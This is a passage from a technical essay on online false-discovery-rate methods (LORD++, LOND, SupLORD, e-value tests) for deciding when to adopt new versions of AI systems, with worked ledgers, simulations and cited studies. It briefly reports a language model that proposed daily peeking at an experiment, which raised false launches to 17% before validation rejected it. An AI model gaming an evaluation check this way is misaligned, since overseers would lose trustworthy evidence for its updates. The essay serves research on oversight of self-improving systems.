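An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let α = 0.05 and W0 = 0.025, with fresh data and exact p-values throughout. The proposer sends a long series of worthless candidates, then one improvement so obvious that it passes any threshold, and repeats this for up to ten improvements. But if the operator ever adopts a worthless candidate, the proposer builds on it and never finds another improvement.

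Suppose each worthless series is long enough to use up almost all of the wealth. The chance of a false adoption before the first improvement is about 2.5%, and every adoption in that run would be false. Between the first and second improvements the chance is again about 2.5%, and the false share would be one half. After k improvements (k ≥ 2), the chance is about 5% and the false share would be 1/(k + 1). Multiplying each chance by its false share and adding the results, with an allowance for runs that already contain a false adoption, gives an FDR of about 10%, twice the target. The mFDR stays within 5% because the runs that avoid an early false adoption collect many sound adoptions, which raises the average number of adoptions.

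The effect could also go the other way, because a bad adoption that breaks something leaves an obvious fault, and the sound adoptions that fix it would lower the proportion of false ones. But an operator who relies on the FDR theorem would have to show that the dependence is harmless. In an adoption loop with fresh data for each candidate, the claim the theorem supports is that the mFDR is at most α.

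The older rule LOND does control the FDR in this situation. Its threshold is α × γ_j × (R(j−1) + 1). If candidate j becomes a false adoption, it makes up 1/(R(j−1) + 1) of all adoptions at that moment, and its share can only shrink afterwards. Its chance of passing times that share is at most α × γ_j, and these products sum to at most α. The argument requires only conditional super-uniformity.

The drawback is that LOND's test is much stricter. For the 260th candidate, after 40 adoptions and with the default schedule, its threshold is about 0.0003. Under LORD++, an adoption at the previous step would alone add about 0.0027 to the threshold.

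### What invalid p-values cost

Real p-values are rarely exact, but the effect of an error in them is easy to calculate from the mFDR proof. The two mFDR bounds below are original calculations from that proof, not published theorems.

Suppose first that a worthless candidate's p-value falls at or below a with probability at most c × a, given the past, where c is a constant above 1. The second line of the proof then gains a factor of c, so the result becomes mFDR ≤ c × α. If false passes are twice as likely as they should be, a 5% target only limits the mFDR to 10%. The operator can correct for this by running LORD++ with α/c. Robertson and colleagues note the corresponding result for the FDR, where the limit becomes α(1 + ε) if the probabilities are too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

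However, the factor c has to hold at the thresholds LORD++ uses, which can be very small. For example, if a p-value comes from a normal approximation with a standard error that is 10% too low, a candidate that ties with the incumbent passes a threshold of 0.05 about 6.9% of the time, 1.4 times as often as it should. At 0.0002, the threshold at step 20 of the ledger, it passes about 0.07% of the time, 3.6 times as often as it should. The factor keeps growing as the threshold shrinks, so a check at the 0.05 level can understate the factor at the thresholds LORD++ uses.

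The other case is worse. Suppose the probability of a false pass is at most a + ε, where ε doesn't shrink with the threshold. This could happen if the verifier, the program or person that scores outputs, occasionally gives a worthless candidate an overwhelming score. Each test then adds ε to the expected number of false adoptions, and after t tests

mFDR ≤ α + ε × t / E[max(R, 1)]

With ε = 0.01, 260 candidates and 40 expected adoptions, the limit is 0.05 + 0.065, or 11.5%. With 1,000 candidates and 10 expected adoptions, it is 105%, which is uninformative because the proportion of false adoptions can't exceed 100%. Lowering α hardly helps, because α affects the extra term only through the number of adoptions. False adoptions also earn wealth like any others, so LORD++ relaxes later thresholds after these errors.

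This error is negligible only if ε is small compared with α times the fraction of candidates adopted. In the example with 40 adoptions out of 260, that product is about 0.008, so a verifier that wrongly gives a decisive pass to one worthless candidate in a hundred is too unreliable, although most teams would probably consider it good. The requirement becomes stricter as improvements become rarer.

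### The realised share and the size of the harm

Even when every condition holds, a process can have an FDR of 5% if 19 runs out of 20 contain no false adoptions and every adoption in the twentieth is false. Javanmard and Montanari note that the share of false discoveries can be much larger than its average when there are few discoveries, as is usual for a system that adopts a handful of changes a year.

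Limiting the average also weakly limits bad runs. If the FDR is at most 5%, the chance that half or more of the adoptions are false is at most 10%, since a higher chance would push the average above 5%. A low mFDR doesn't guarantee even this, since in the earlier example with an mFDR of 2.5%, every adoption was false in half of the runs.

The theorem also limits only the proportion of adoptions that are false, not the harm they do. Suppose 39 sound adoptions each raise a system's score by 0.1 points, and one false adoption lowers it by 10 points. The false share is 2.5%, which is within a 5% target, but the system's score has fallen by 6.1 points. An operator who wants to prevent this needs a limit on the harm any one change can do, such as a separate test that rejects large regressions.

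### Moments chosen by looking at the results

The FDR theorem holds at every step number chosen in advance, such as the 260th candidate. It doesn't cover a time that depends on the results, such as the time of the hundredth rejection, an example given in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024). Operators often choose such times, as when they stop a programme after enough improvements or call an audit after a suspicious one. *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* (Grandhi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for its own procedures. Bounding the average false share at each fixed time does not bound the chance that the share exceeds a given threshold at some time.

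The earlier example, with ten obvious improvements separated by long series of worthless candidates, shows the difference if all the p-values are made independent, so that a false adoption no longer affects what comes later. The FDR at any fixed step is now at most 5%. But if the operator stops as soon as a candidate passes narrowly, or at the end if none does, the FDR at the moment of stopping is about 10%. The real improvements pass by a huge margin, so a narrow pass is almost always a mistake, and the calculation is the same as before.

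The mFDR limit still holds when the decision to stop testing depends on earlier results. Whether testing continues to step j is known before candidate j is tested, so the four-line proof works with the sums cut off at the stopping point. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (Xu and Ramdas, 2020) lists LORD as controlling the mFDR at such stopping times but the FDR only at fixed times.

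To control the FDR itself at any moment, statisticians use a stricter measure called SupFDR, which is the highest false share reached in each run, averaged over runs. The share at a chosen moment can't exceed the highest share, so a SupFDR of at most α keeps the FDR within α whenever the operator stops. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) gives a counterexample to the reverse, in which the FDR is at most α at every possible stopping moment but the SupFDR exceeds α. Fischer and colleagues prove that the SupFDR in such cases is still at most α(1 + log(1/α)), or about 20% when α is 5%.

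LOND controls the SupFDR under conditional super-uniformity, by the same calculation that gave its FDR limit. That calculation counts each false adoption as a share of the adoptions made up to and including it. This share never grows as more adoptions follow, so the sum of these shares is always at least as large as the current proportion of adoptions that are false.

An operator who prefers LORD++ can calculate a separate limit from its ledger. Xu and Ramdas use a result that Katsevich and Ramdas proved in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018). With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual false share satisfies

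V(t)/R(t) ≤ L × (1 + α_1 + … + α_t) / R(t)

at every step with at least one adoption, where L = log(1/δ) / log(1 + log(1/δ)). For 95% confidence, L is about 2.16. The result needs only conditional super-uniformity, and because it holds at all steps at once, the operator can look at the ledger first and then choose when to apply it.

The limit is loose when there are few adoptions. After 40 adoptions, the LORD++ thresholds add up to at most 2.0, which limits the false share to about 16%, or six of the 40. After 10 adoptions the limit is 32%, and after two it exceeds 100%. Still, it applies to the actual run, unlike the guarantee in the FDR theorem.

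Xu and Ramdas's procedure, SupLORD, sets its rewards so that this limit stays below a chosen value. The user chooses a maximum false share, an acceptable chance of exceeding it and the number of adoptions after which the protection begins. In their simulations these were 15%, 5% and 30 adoptions. Those settings give a starting wealth of about 0.036, a reward of the same size for each of the first 29 adoptions and a reward of about 0.069 for each one after that. From the 30th adoption onwards, there is at most a 5% chance that the false share ever reaches 15%. The average of its highest value from then on is at most about 9.8%, and so is the FDR at any later stopping moment.

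SupLORD needs neither independence nor monotone thresholds, so it can use a schedule that spends faster when there is plenty of wealth. On a database of 172,328 hypotheses about mouse genes, with its protection starting after 100 rejections, it rejected 18,793 null hypotheses, compared with 12,352 for LORD. An earlier version of LORD that limits the chance of a high proportion of false rejections rejected only eight. LORD's target was an FDR of 5% and SupLORD's was looser, so their counts are not directly comparable. Nobody knows how many of the rejections were correct.

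The delay is a bigger problem for adoption loops than for gene databases. A system that makes 40 evenly spaced adoptions in five years would reach its 30th late in the fourth year, and SupLORD's guarantee does not cover stopping before then. An operator who may need to stop earlier could use LOND and accept its stricter thresholds. More recent procedures also control the SupFDR from the first test. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026) develop several in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*. These allow any dependence between tests and are partly intended for language-model agents that generate and test hypotheses one after another.

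## Testing one candidate: the null hypothesis and its p-value

The LORD++ theorems take each p-value as given. But a p-value is valid only for a stated null hypothesis, which the operator chooses. That choice determines which version the candidate has to beat and by how much, and therefore what counts as a false adoption.

### Better, or not much worse

The null hypothesis used so far is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent (Δ ≤ 0). Under this definition, every true adoption raises the average score, and only false adoptions can lower it. An operator who finds replacements disruptive can require a larger improvement by testing Δ ≤ γ instead, where γ is the smallest gain worth having, such as half a point.

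A team may want to adopt a cheaper model or a simpler prompt even if it doesn't raise the score. A candidate of exactly equal quality would rarely pass a test for improvement, so the usual solution is a non-inferiority test, which comes from drug trials. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse by at least a margin m (Δ ≤ −m), so rejecting it means concluding that any loss is smaller than m.

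These small losses can add up. With a margin of 1 point, a candidate that loses 0.9 points is an acceptable replacement, and adopting it is a true discovery. Ten such adoptions in a row lose 9 points in total, and none of them is a false adoption.

In practice, few candidates so close to the margin would pass. Suppose each test uses 10,000 fresh tasks at the 0.05 level, and the candidate and the incumbent differ on 10% of tasks. A candidate that loses 0.9 points then passes about 9% of the time, one that loses 0.5 points about 47%, and one of equal quality about 93%. Drift is more likely to come from candidates with moderate losses. If a proposer keeps sending candidates that are half a point worse than the incumbent, about 21 attempts will produce ten adoptions and a loss of 5 points.

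A margin also weakens the significance budget as a safeguard. A change that does nothing, such as a reworded comment in the code, is a true discovery under a non-inferiority null and passes easily. A proposer could therefore earn any amount of LORD++ budget with changes that have no effect, then spend it on doubtful ones.

### Comparing with a fixed version

The operator can stop drift by comparing every candidate with the original version instead of the incumbent. Without a false adoption, the system can never fall more than one margin below where it started. The weakness is that a system that has improved can lose most of its gains. If it is now 10 points above the original, a candidate that loses 9 of those points still passes.

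China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, uses a fixed reference of this kind. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a maker that retrains a model on new data must apply for a new registration if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise the update counts as minor and the maker can handle it internally. The fixed reference stops small changes from adding up unnoticed, but the rule lets an update through unless there is evidence of a difference, whereas an adoption loop should require evidence of an improvement. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 86% is not statistically significant when each version is tested on a separate set of 200 cases, so a small evaluation makes a harmful update easier to approve.

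A third option is an absolute standard. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied AI agents that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether a company should launch a product feature. They tested every new version of the agent on simulated data in which the right answer was "no", and deployed it only if they could show that its rate of wrong "yes" answers was below a fixed limit. They also compared every version with the same standard analysis, which avoids a build-up of differences between successive versions. An operator could require each new version both to meet such a limit and to pass a test for improvement over the incumbent.

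### Bio-creep in medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of medical AI software agree in advance on a procedure for checking updates, then deploy them without a new review each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines what could go wrong, mainly "bio-creep", a term from drug trials for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one accepted.

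They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). One version is an acceptable replacement for another if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They compared six policies:

- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed never changes the first version.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the first version at the 0.05 level.
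- Reset tests each candidate against the latest approved version at the 0.05 level.
- BAC requires each candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.
- BABR has the same requirement but earns more testing budget when the system demonstrably improves.

BAC takes its name from the error rate it controls, the bad approval count. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version, and the count is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window. BAC tests the candidate against the earlier versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It can use the full significance level for each test, because a bad approval requires the candidate to pass the first comparison it should fail.

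BABR controls two "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on both measures. The first ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the second divides the number of bad benchmarks by the same total. As with the mFDR, the guarantee covers the ratio of expected values. Feng and colleagues did not use approvals in the denominator because a maker could inflate them by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other. Only new benchmarks earn budget, which also removes the reward for changes that do nothing.

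Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a target of 0.2 for BAC and BABR and a window of 15 time steps. In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched each time, so adopting two in a row leaves the system 1.25 points worse on both. In the second simulation, proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average number of approved changes and the final specificity and sensitivity in percent.

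| Policy | Changes, steady decline | Final scores | Changes, decline and improvement | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.7 / 78.8 | 0 | 69.7 / 69.7 |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.8 / 77.9 | 42.4 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.9 / 71.5 | 2.7 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| BAC | 1.0 | 78.1 / 77.8 | 1.9 | 79.9 / 79.9 |
| BABR | 0.9 | 78.2 / 77.7 | 1.9 | 79.9 / 79.9 |

Reset lost about 7 points on each measure in the first simulation, although each approved change had passed a proper test against the version then in use. Baseline resisted that decline, but in the second simulation it made up to 6.3 bad approvals per window on average, because once the system had improved, almost any proposal was acceptable compared with the first version. BAC and BABR made no bad approvals in either simulation, though 50 runs without an error are compatible with an error in up to about 6% of runs.

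This protection slowed improvement. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, average specificity over 20 steps was 79.0% under Blind, 77.0% under Reset, 75.7% under BABR and 75.3% under BAC, compared with 68.2% without any updates. All the updating policies still ended at about 80%.

BAC failed when the ranking of the versions changed over time. Its final specificity was 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the version that never changed, because updates that looked better in one period were worse in the next. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

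### Protecting what already works

A candidate can raise the average score while doing worse on tasks that the incumbent handles well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets separate conditions for failures and successes. If a share Z of the incumbent's attempts fail, the candidate's gains on those failures must raise the overall score by at least λ. On tasks where the incumbent already succeeds, the average size of the change in score, whether gain or loss, must be at most δ. The overall gain is then at least λ − (1 − Z)δ. If the incumbent fails 30% of the time and δ is 2 points, λ must be more than 1.4 points to guarantee an overall gain.

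Under this rule the guaranteed gains add up across adoptions, whereas under a margin the permitted losses add up. But the rule treats all the permitted change as a loss, so no candidate can pass once the system is good enough that the possible gain is smaller than (1 − Z)δ plus the evaluation error. The operator also needs new reference data after every adoption, because the new incumbent fails on different tasks.

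### The exact paired sign test

For tasks with a pass or fail result, the operator can test Δ ≤ 0 by running both versions on the same fresh tasks and counting only those where the results differ. If the candidate wins n₊ of M such tasks, the p-value is the chance of at least n₊ heads in M fair coin flips:

p = [C(M, n₊) + C(M, n₊ + 1) + … + C(M, M)] / 2^M

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from M. This is the calculation that gave 0.021 for 15 wins out of 20.

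Sun and colleagues, who used this test in their forest-cover experiment, prove that it is valid for any number of tasks. Let q₊ be the probability that only the candidate passes a random task and q₋ the probability that only the incumbent does, so Δ = q₊ − q₋. If Δ ≤ 0, the candidate's chance of winning a task on which the results differ is q₊/(q₊ + q₋), which is at most one half. Its number of wins therefore tends to be no higher than the number of heads in as many tosses of a fair coin. This holds for every value of M, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance how often the versions will differ. If the tasks are freshly drawn, it also holds regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, which is a condition of the mFDR theorem.

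Pairing removes the noise from differences in task difficulty. Suppose both versions pass 60% of tasks. If each version attempts a different set of 2,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about 1.5 points. If both attempt the same 2,000 tasks and their results differ on 5% of them, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

The p-value is smallest when the candidate wins all M disagreements, in which case it equals 1/2^M. The worked ledger reached a threshold of 0.00004 without any adoptions. To meet that threshold, a candidate needs at least 15 disagreements, and with exactly 15 it must win them all. Winning 14 out of 14 gives a p-value of 0.00006, which is too high. With 100 disagreements, the candidate needs 70 wins to meet the same threshold, or 60 to meet the ledger's most lenient threshold, 0.0348.

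Small evaluation sets can therefore make adoption impossible. If two versions differ on only four of 40 tasks, the p-value is 0.0625 even when the candidate wins all four. An operator should work out the smallest possible p-value before testing, because LORD++ deducts the threshold from the budget even if the candidate has no chance of passing.

The sign test is unsuitable for graded scores if the operator cares about the average. A candidate that gains 0.01 on 60% of tasks and loses 0.5 on the other 40% wins most comparisons, but its average score falls by 0.194. Wins can even form a cycle. Suppose three versions score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on three equally common kinds of task. The second beats the first on two kinds out of three, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A loop that tested only for more wins than losses could cycle through them forever while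 the average score stayed at 2. Every adoption would still count as true, because the null hypothesis it rejected would be false.

For graded scores, or for any margin other than zero, the operator can use a lower confidence bound on the average difference. A candidate passes at threshold a if the bound, calculated with error probability a, is above γ or −m. Sun and colleagues give such a bound for scores between 0 and 1.

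### Faults that fresh data does not cure

Each of the following faults can spoil a p-value even if nobody has seen the evaluation tasks before.

#### Peeking

The sign test assumes that the operator doesn't decide when to stop by looking at the results. If two versions are equally good but sometimes differ, and the operator keeps adding tasks and repeats the test after each one, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 by chance. In the study of AI data analysts by Sun and colleagues, a language model proposed checking a 14-day product experiment every day instead of once at the end. This raised the rate of false launches to 17%, against a target of 5%. After the validation procedure rejected this change, the model proposed a rule that required an extremely small p-value for an early launch and changed the threshold for the last day. The final version had a false launch rate of 4.3%.

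ZayxShawn avoids the problem with a test that allows constant checking. The test starts with a wealth of 1, separate from the ledger's alpha-wealth, and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at every disagreement. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it. If the candidate is no better, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/a is at most a. At a level of 0.05, the operator can therefore adopt the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

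In an experiment with one large improvement to find, this rule used about 18% fewer evaluations than a rule that always scored the full set. However, it requires stronger proof when evidence is scarce. A candidate that wins every disagreement needs eight wins to pass at 0.05, compared with five under the sign test, and 25 to pass at 0.00004, compared with 15.

#### Testing the best of K as if it were one

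Suppose a proposer sends eight candidates that all tie with the incumbent, and the operator tests only the one with the best result. If the results are independent and each has exactly a 5% chance of passing, the chance that the best one passes is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%.

Multiplying the smallest of the K p-values by K gives a valid p-value, no matter how the results are related. This correction often requires few extra wins. With 20 disagreements, the best of eight candidates needs 16 wins to pass at 0.05, compared with 15 for a single candidate. The operator can also choose one candidate using development data and test only that one on fresh tasks, which needs no correction.

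A larger evaluation set does not remove the need for a test. In the forest-cover experiment by Sun and colleagues, the rule that adopts the best-looking candidate whenever it shows any gain made 75 false adoptions with 2,000 examples and 71 with 10,000. Reusing the same examples contributed to these errors, but the best of several nearly tied candidates will usually show some gain however large the set is.

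#### Reruns with new seeds

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An operator who reruns a failed test with a new random seed gives the candidate another chance to pass. If five runs were independent, a worthless candidate would pass at least one of them 23% of the time at the 0.05 level. Runs on the same tasks are partly related, so the true figure is usually lower but still above 5%. For this reason, Sun and colleagues' procedure for AI data analysts allows one binding run per decision. An operator who wants several runs can fix the number in advance and average the results for each task.

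Switching to a different test after a failure has a similar effect. In one of their examples, two tests each had an error rate near 5%, and using the second whenever the first failed raised the rate to 5.87%.

#### Correlated tasks counted as independent

Five runs on each of 100 tasks are not 500 independent results. Five questions about one document or five bugs in one code library are also related, because a change that helps with one will often help with the others. If the score differences within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is three times what a test for independent tasks assumes. A nominal 5% test then gives a false pass about 17% of the time. At a threshold of 0.00004, false passes are nearly 300 times as common as they should be.

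Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated an extreme case with a correlation of 0.95 within each cluster and 20,000 trials in which the candidate was not good enough to adopt. The candidate passed with probability 0.728 when the test treated every row of data as independent, and with probability 0.0127 when the test first combined each cluster into a single observation. This fix is simple, but the operator has to know which tasks belong to the same cluster. Drawing one task at random from each cluster also works and keeps the results as passes and failures, so the sign test still applies.

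### Requiring a gain in every environment

A valid test can still measure the wrong thing if its tasks differ from those that matter. Guo's method, also called Evidence-Gated Research, requires the operator to list the environments in which a candidate must be better, such as clean and noisy inputs, and to set a minimum gain for each. The null hypothesis is that the candidate misses the required gain in at least one environment.

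The method works as follows:

1. The operator freezes the candidate before opening the evaluation data. Any later change creates a new candidate that needs new data, and Guo's simulations confirm that reusing the old data raises the error rate.
2. In each environment, both versions attempt the same tasks, and a betting test like ZayxShawn's accumulates evidence. Its wealth at the end is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.
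3. The smallest e-value becomes the evidence for the candidate as a whole.
4. An online rule sets the threshold, and the operator adopts the candidate if the smallest e-value reaches it.

Taking the smallest e-value is valid without correcting for the number of environments, even if the environments aren't independent. If the candidate misses the required gain somewhere, the smallest e-value can't exceed the one from that environment, which is unlikely to be large. With p-values, the operator would take the largest. But a good candidate then has to pass in every environment. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of three independent environments, it passes in all three only 51% of the time.

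Testing the environments one at a time and stopping at the first failure saves data. In Guo's replay of 600 pairs of candidate and incumbent, it reduced the average number of observations per candidate from 1,600 to 702, while the share of good candidates detected stayed at 64.8%.

Guo then simulated a search in which some changes helped in both a development and an audit environment, while others helped in development but did harm in the audit. Each of 5,000 runs had 20 steps. A procedure that correctly controlled the FDR for the development environment had an FDR of 0.621 when Guo counted an adoption as false unless it produced the required gain in both environments. The procedure's null hypothesis left out the audit environment, where the harm occurred. The versions of Evidence-Gated Research made no false adoptions in these runs.

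Most of that improvement came from including the second environment. A simpler rule that compared average scores in both environments had an FDR of only 0.034. It detected 87% of the good candidates, compared with 20% and 25% for the two versions of Evidence-Gated Research, and its final audit score was higher (0.705, compared with 0.642 and 0.657). In a search this short and with plenty of real improvements, formal error control did more harm than good. In Guo's longer streams, however, testing each candidate separately in both environments, with no correction across candidates, had produced at least one false adoption in 99.9% of runs after 500 worthless candidates.

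Even with a complete list of environments, a test can miss a decline in something the score doesn't measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that each update in a series can raise the number of tasks a program solves within a time limit while lowering the number it would solve with unlimited time. Testing with a longer time limit can reveal the decline.

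## Dependence between tests

A p-value can be valid on its own and still depend on the p-values of other tests. If two live experiments share a control group of users, an unusually dissatisfied control group makes both candidates look better. When candidates are scored on the same sample of tasks, the chance selection of those tasks affects all their scores. If an operator scores the incumbent once and reuses the score, any error in it affects every later comparison. These tests share noise even if nobody designs a candidate with the evaluation data in mind.

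### One stored score, many comparisons

Running the incumbent again for every candidate doubles the number of evaluation runs, so a team may store the incumbent's score and reuse it. If the incumbent and each candidate have scores with independent, normally distributed errors and the same standard error s, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √2 × s. To pass the ledger's first threshold, 0.0152, a candidate must beat the stored score by 2.165 × √2 × s, or about 3.06s.

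If the stored score is 2s too low, a candidate that only ties with the incumbent passes if it scores at least 1.06s above its true value. This happens about 14.4% of the time, more than nine times as often as the threshold allows. The next tied candidate has the same advantage, so at the same threshold it also passes about 14% of the time. LORD++ lowers the threshold after each failure, but not by enough to offset this advantage. With the ledger's first five thresholds, the chance of adopting at least one of five tied candidates is about 20%, compared with 2.2% if the operator measures the incumbent afresh each time.

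A stored score is this low only about 2.3% of the time, and it is as likely to be too high as too low. Averaged over all possible errors in the stored score, a tied candidate passes 1.52% of the time, which is the intended rate. Each p-value is therefore valid on its own, but the p-values are not independent. If one tied candidate passes, the stored score is probably too low, and a second tied candidate compared with the same score passes about 15% of the time instead of 1.5%. This breaks conditional super-uniformity, the requirement that a worthless candidate's p-value be valid given the results of earlier tests.

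The shared error makes false adoptions come in clusters. Suppose an operator compares 20 candidates that are each exactly as good as one fixed version, at a threshold of 0.0152. The expected number of false adoptions is 0.30 whether or not the operator reuses the fixed version's score. With a fresh score each time, the chance of at least one false adoption is 26%, and the average number when there are any is about 1.2. With one stored score, the chance falls to about 14%, but the average rises to about 2.1. Because every adoption here is false, the FDR equals the chance of at least one false adoption, so it falls by the same amount.

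In an adoption loop, unlike in this example, each adoption replaces the incumbent. If the operator stores the winning candidate's score as the new reference, that score tends to be too high, because the candidate passed partly by luck. When a tied candidate passes against a stored score that was 2s too low, its own score is on average about 1.6s too high. A later candidate with a real gain of 4s would then pass the 0.0152 threshold only 26% of the time, compared with 83% if the stored score were accurate.

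The bias makes the operator miss improvements, but it also protects against false adoptions. The adoption that set the stored score makes that score more likely to be too high, and each later failure increases that likelihood. Given only the earlier decisions, a worthless candidate therefore has no more than its stated chance of passing, and the mFDR limit still holds. This short argument assumes that the scores have independent errors, and it is not a published theorem. The protection disappears if the operator compares every candidate with a fixed version, because a score that is too low then stays in use after a candidate passes. It can also fail if the proposer sees the scores and not just the decisions.

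Measuring the new incumbent on fresh tasks after each adoption removes the bias from the winner's luck. Scoring the incumbent on more tasks than the candidates also helps, because it reduces the standard error of the stored score. If that score is two of its standard errors too low, a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent passes about 14% of the time when both are scored on the same number of tasks, and about 5% of the time when the incumbent is scored on nine times as many.

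### LORD and SAFFRON under positive, local dependence

The original FDR theorem for LORD++ requires each worthless candidate's p-value to be independent of all the others. Fisher (2022), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence*, relaxes this. He proves that LORD++, which he calls LORD, and SAFFRON keep the FDR at or below α under three conditions:

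- Each worthless candidate's p-value is valid given the information that set its threshold.
- The p-values have positive regression dependence. If a worthless candidate's p-value is higher, the other p-values are at least as likely to be high too.
- Lowering any p-value never reduces the total number of adoptions.

Together, these conditions mean that when a worthless candidate has a small p-value, there are usually more adoptions overall. Under positive dependence, false adoptions therefore tend to occur in runs with more adoptions, where each makes up a smaller share of the total. This is the opposite of the case the independence proof had to rule out, in which false adoptions cluster in runs with few adoptions.

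Fisher shows that a continuous p-value can meet the validity condition only if it is independent of the information that set its threshold, which he calls local dependence, or if the test is weaker than it needs to be. This is because, if the p-value is valid given the past but still related to it, the operator could replace it with the probability, given the past, of a p-value at least that small. The replacement is never larger, is sometimes smaller, and is independent of the past. A stored score that changes at each adoption makes the test weaker in this way, which is why it blocks real improvements.

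An operator can handle local dependence by setting each test's threshold without using the results that test may depend on. Suppose five candidates run each week against one control group, and every week has new users. Results from the same week are related because they share a control group, but they are unrelated to results from other weeks. The operator therefore sets all five thresholds before the week begins, using only results from earlier weeks.

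Fisher gives a rule for setting the thresholds in a batch. It takes α times the number of adoptions so far (or α if there are none), subtracts all the thresholds used so far, and divides a fixed fraction π of the remainder equally over the batch. With α = 0.05, π = 0.5 and five candidates a week, each candidate in the first week has a threshold of 0.005. If two pass, each threshold in the second week is (0.10 − 0.025) × 0.5 / 5 = 0.0075.

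The theorem also covers some stopping rules that depend on the results. An operator can stop at the hundredth adoption, or at a preset last step if that comes sooner, because under this rule a smaller p-value can't reduce the final number of adoptions. Stopping after a suspiciously narrow pass doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier example in which such a rule doubled the FDR.

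### LOND under positive dependence

Fisher's theorem doesn't cover the case where the operator uses a fixed version's stored score for years. The dependence is positive but never ends, so there are no independent earlier results from which to set a threshold. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, prove that LOND controls the FDR here if the p-values have positive regression dependence and each is valid on its own, even if they are not valid conditional on the past.

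As in the earlier argument for LOND, a false adoption that passes because the threshold is more lenient also makes up a smaller share of all adoptions. Under positive dependence, these two effects still offset each other, even when the p-values are not valid given the past.

The result doesn't apply directly to a loop that stores each winner's score. A lucky high score helps a candidate in its own test, but that score then becomes the reference and puts the next candidate at a disadvantage. The tests just before and just after an adoption are therefore negatively related. For that loop, LOND's guarantee has to come from the earlier argument about decisions alone.

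### Experiments that overlap in time

A live experiment may take four weeks while new candidates arrive every week. Each experiment usually needs its threshold at the start, because the threshold helps determine when a sequential test can stop. The operator therefore sets the threshold without knowing the results of experiments still in progress.

One shortcut is to apply LORD to the finished tests and ignore those still running. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if many tests start before any finish, they all get the same threshold. In the ledger that threshold would be 0.0152, and 20 independent tied candidates would produce at least one false adoption 26% of the time. In a simulation of overlapping tests with a 5% target, this shortcut controlled the FDR and the mFDR only when at least 40% of the hypotheses were real effects.

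Zrnic and colleagues instead give each test a "conflict set", which contains the tests that are still running or may share data with it. They set the new test's threshold as if every test in this set had the least favorable outcome. Under LORD++, an adoption therefore adds nothing to the threshold of a test in conflict with it. If the fourth experiment in the ledger had begun before the third ended, the fourth's threshold would have been 0.0009 instead of 0.0161, and its candidate would have failed.

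With no conflicts, the procedure is ordinary LORD, LOND or SAFFRON. As the conflict sets grow to include every earlier test, it becomes alpha-spending, so the test levels are only as strict as the actual overlap requires. The main guarantee is for the mFDR and assumes that the number of tests that start before a given test ends is unrelated to that test's p-value. Zrnic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters when strong candidates finish early.

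If an operator tests two candidates against the same incumbent and adopts one, they need to compare the other with the newly adopted version.

Zrnic and colleagues also argue that the mFDR suits decentralised testing, because separate teams can pool their discoveries and still control it. This control fails when teams make few adoptions, because the denominator of each team's mFDR is its expected number of adoptions, with zero counted as one. If ten teams each test one worthless candidate at level 0.05, each has an mFDR of 5%. Across all ten, the expected number of false adoptions is 0.5 and the denominator is about 1.1, so the pooled mFDR is about 45%. Several small teams working on one system should therefore share a ledger.

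### Modified LORD for any dependence

Javanmard and Montanari give a version of LORD that controls the FDR however the p-values depend on each other. It sets the threshold at

α_j = ξ_j × W(τ)

where W(τ) is the wealth just after the latest adoption (or the starting wealth if there has been none) and ξ_j is a fixed coefficient. Unlike in ordinary LORD, the coefficient depends on the total number of tests so far, so an adoption doesn't restart the schedule. If W0 is at most the reward b0, the rule controls the FDR when

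Σ ξ_j(1 + log j) ≤ α/b0

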